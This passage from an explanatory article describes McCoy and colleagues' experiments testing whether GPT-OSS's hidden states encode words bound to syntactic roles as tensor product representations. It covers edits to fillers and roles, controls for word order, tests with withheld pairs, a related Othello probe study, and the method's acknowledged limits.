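The experiments on full stops show what a new decoder can use, but the language model may not use the same information. To address this, McCoy and colleagues made GPT-OSS process the formula's vectors itself. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, turning active sentences into passive ones, changing the past tense to the present, and turning statements into questions. For every token that could differ between prompts, they replaced the hidden state in all 25 layers with the formula's vector, and GPT-OSS produced its answer from these vectors.

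The most successful scheme treated each state as a record of its own token and all earlier ones, with task-specific roles. Each role combined the position of the recorded word with the position of the state that recorded it. In "The spy helped the poet", the state at "poet" would contain "spy" in the role "subject noun, recorded at the object noun". With this scheme, average accuracy came within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on every task. Schemes that limited each state to its own token did worse, so the states apparently combine information about several words.

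McCoy and colleagues then applied constituent surgery to these states. They tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and GPT-OSS gave the predicted answer in 90.3% of cases on average. Some edits changed a filler. Replacing 3 with 8 in "−2 + 3 × −4" should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits changed a role. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" should make the model respond as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the tense task, such edits worked for 98.0% of adjectives, 89.2% of prepositional phrases and 95.8% of relative clauses. Moving a relative clause can also require a verb's agreement in the output to change from singular to plural.

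The edits to roles are better evidence than the edits to fillers. To replace "spy" with "astronaut", the researchers changed the states of that word and every later token, in every layer. If the formula is accurate, this is almost the same as running the model on the sentence about the astronaut, so the new answer is unsurprising. An edit to a role leaves the tokens where they are. "Polite" still stands between "the" and "tourists", but the model answers as if it described "economists". The edit can't work by overwriting built-in position vectors, because GPT-OSS has none in its residual stream.

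Editing only a word's own state was usually enough to change a filler, even though later states still encoded the old word. This worked much less well for roles. McCoy and colleagues conclude that a word's identity is fairly local, while information about structure is spread over many tokens.

### Sentence structure or word order

A scheme based purely on word order was almost as accurate as the syntactic one on the three grammatical tasks, so the edits might have worked by changing a word's place in the sequence. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared edits that make the same change in word order but different changes in structure:

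- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In both cases, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place. In the first, it moves from a phrase modifying the subject to the object. In the second, it moves from the object to a phrase modifying the object. If only word order matters, the edit computed for one sentence should work on the other. The researchers also tried moving adjectives in the opposite direction and using relative clauses. In each cell below, the first figure is for sentences with a modified subject and the second for those with a modified object:

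| Task and modifier | Adjective moves | Sentence's own edit | The other sentence's edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive, prepositional phrase | later | 100%, 94% | 0%, 0% |
| | earlier | 100%, 94% | 3%, 0% |
| Passive, relative clause | later | 100%, 99% | 0%, 3% |
| | earlier | 100%, 100% | 53%, 7% |
| Tense, prepositional phrase | later | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| | earlier | 100%, 100% | 3%, 7% |
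| Tense, relative clause | later | 98%, 100% | 4%, 38% |
| | earlier | 98%, 100% | 39%, 61% |

The results rule out an explanation based only on word order, although for relative clauses the wrong edit sometimes worked. The model could still be using roles defined by nearby words. In the first sentence, the adjective moves from after "behind the" to after "recognizes the", and in the second it does the reverse, so a model that tracked only these neighbours would also need different edits. In the sentences with relative clauses, the later position follows the same words in both, which might be why the wrong edit worked more often there.

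### Words in unseen roles

A good fit does not prove that the network combines words with roles, because a formula with enough dimensions can fit well by memorising an unrelated vector for every pair, such as "cats as subject". McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs while fitting the formula. For example, they might fit it to sentences with "doctor" as an object but never as a subject, then test whether it predicts the hidden state for a sentence with "doctor" as the subject. The prediction can succeed only if the network's vector for the withheld pair has something in common with its vectors for other pairs containing the same word or role.

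If an input contains n unseen pairs, a formula that identified the words but not their positions would have to guess among n! arrangements. Its accuracy would be 1/n!, or about 17% for three pairs. The fits to full stops were substantially more accurate than this, except in the first layer of some models. So were nearly all the list networks, and GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

The researchers checked the test on two networks they had built. One used tensor products, and the other assigned a random vector to each pair. The formula fitted both networks almost perfectly on familiar pairs, but on unseen pairs it worked only for the tensor-product network.

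The test needed an extra penalty to discourage the formula from using more dimensions than necessary. In the trials used to set the penalty's strength, accuracy with the penalty rose from 0% to between 86% and 90% in three language models on inputs with five unseen pairs. For arithmetic in GPT-OSS, accuracy with two unseen pairs rose from 8% to 43%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The final tests used different pairs, so tuning the penalty does not explain the successes.

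A separate group reached a similar conclusion about the network trained to play Othello. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) treated the 64 squares as roles and their contents (the current player's piece, the opponent's, or nothing) as fillers. Earlier probes had used a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations. The new probe combined a vector for the square with one for its contents, and matched the earlier accuracy of 99% with 58% as many parameters. Edits based on it changed the network's legal moves as predicted, but so did edits based on the separate directions. The evidence for shared structure is therefore the reduction in parameters. Part of that reduction comes from redundancy in the earlier probes, which used three directions per square when two are enough to distinguish three possibilities.

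### Limits and replies

In the 2026 experiments, McCoy and colleagues chose the roles themselves. If none of the role schemes they try fits, they can't tell whether the network lacks this kind of structure or they have overlooked the right scheme. They reply that they wanted to study how a network represents information, so they chose tasks where it was fairly clear what the network had to represent. This is a sound reason, but nobody has a complete list of roles for ordinary text. McCoy and colleagues expect that extending the method will require learned roles, as in the SCAN experiment.

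A scheme can also fit because it is richer than the network's own. If a network records only positions from the left, a scheme with positions from both ends can reproduce it without using the positions from the right. A good fit therefore shows that the scheme makes enough distinctions, but the network may not make all of them. McCoy and colleagues accept this and claim only that some tensor product representation fits. They say that identifying the network's own scheme would require removing distinctions until the fit got worse. They also show that having more roles does not guarantee a better fit. In the list networks, the scheme based on neighbouring letters had 729 roles but always did worse than the scheme based on positions from both ends, which had 21.

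The formula can't identify the exact method of binding either. The main alternatives to tensor products are special cases of the formula, so a network that used one of them would also pass.

The sentences came from templates with a small vocabulary, and a simple program could solve all six GPT-OSS tasks perfectly. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that most real language is less regular. They favour Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbol systems. The failed edits are consistent with this view, but errors in the fitted formula could have caused some of the failures.

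The method also describes the hidden states without explaining how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues compare this to describing a finished feather rather than how a feather grows. They do not claim that any layer multiplies fillers by roles. An edit can show that moving "polite" to the subject role changes the answer, but it does not identify the attention heads that assigned the original role or the heads that use it.

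The finding that networks combine words and roles systematically seems to conflict with many earlier studies, in which networks often failed to handle a known word in a new position. For example, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build systematic representations only for combinations it saw in training. Their own tests withheld pairs from the formula, not from the network, so the results are compatible with this explanation but do not test it.
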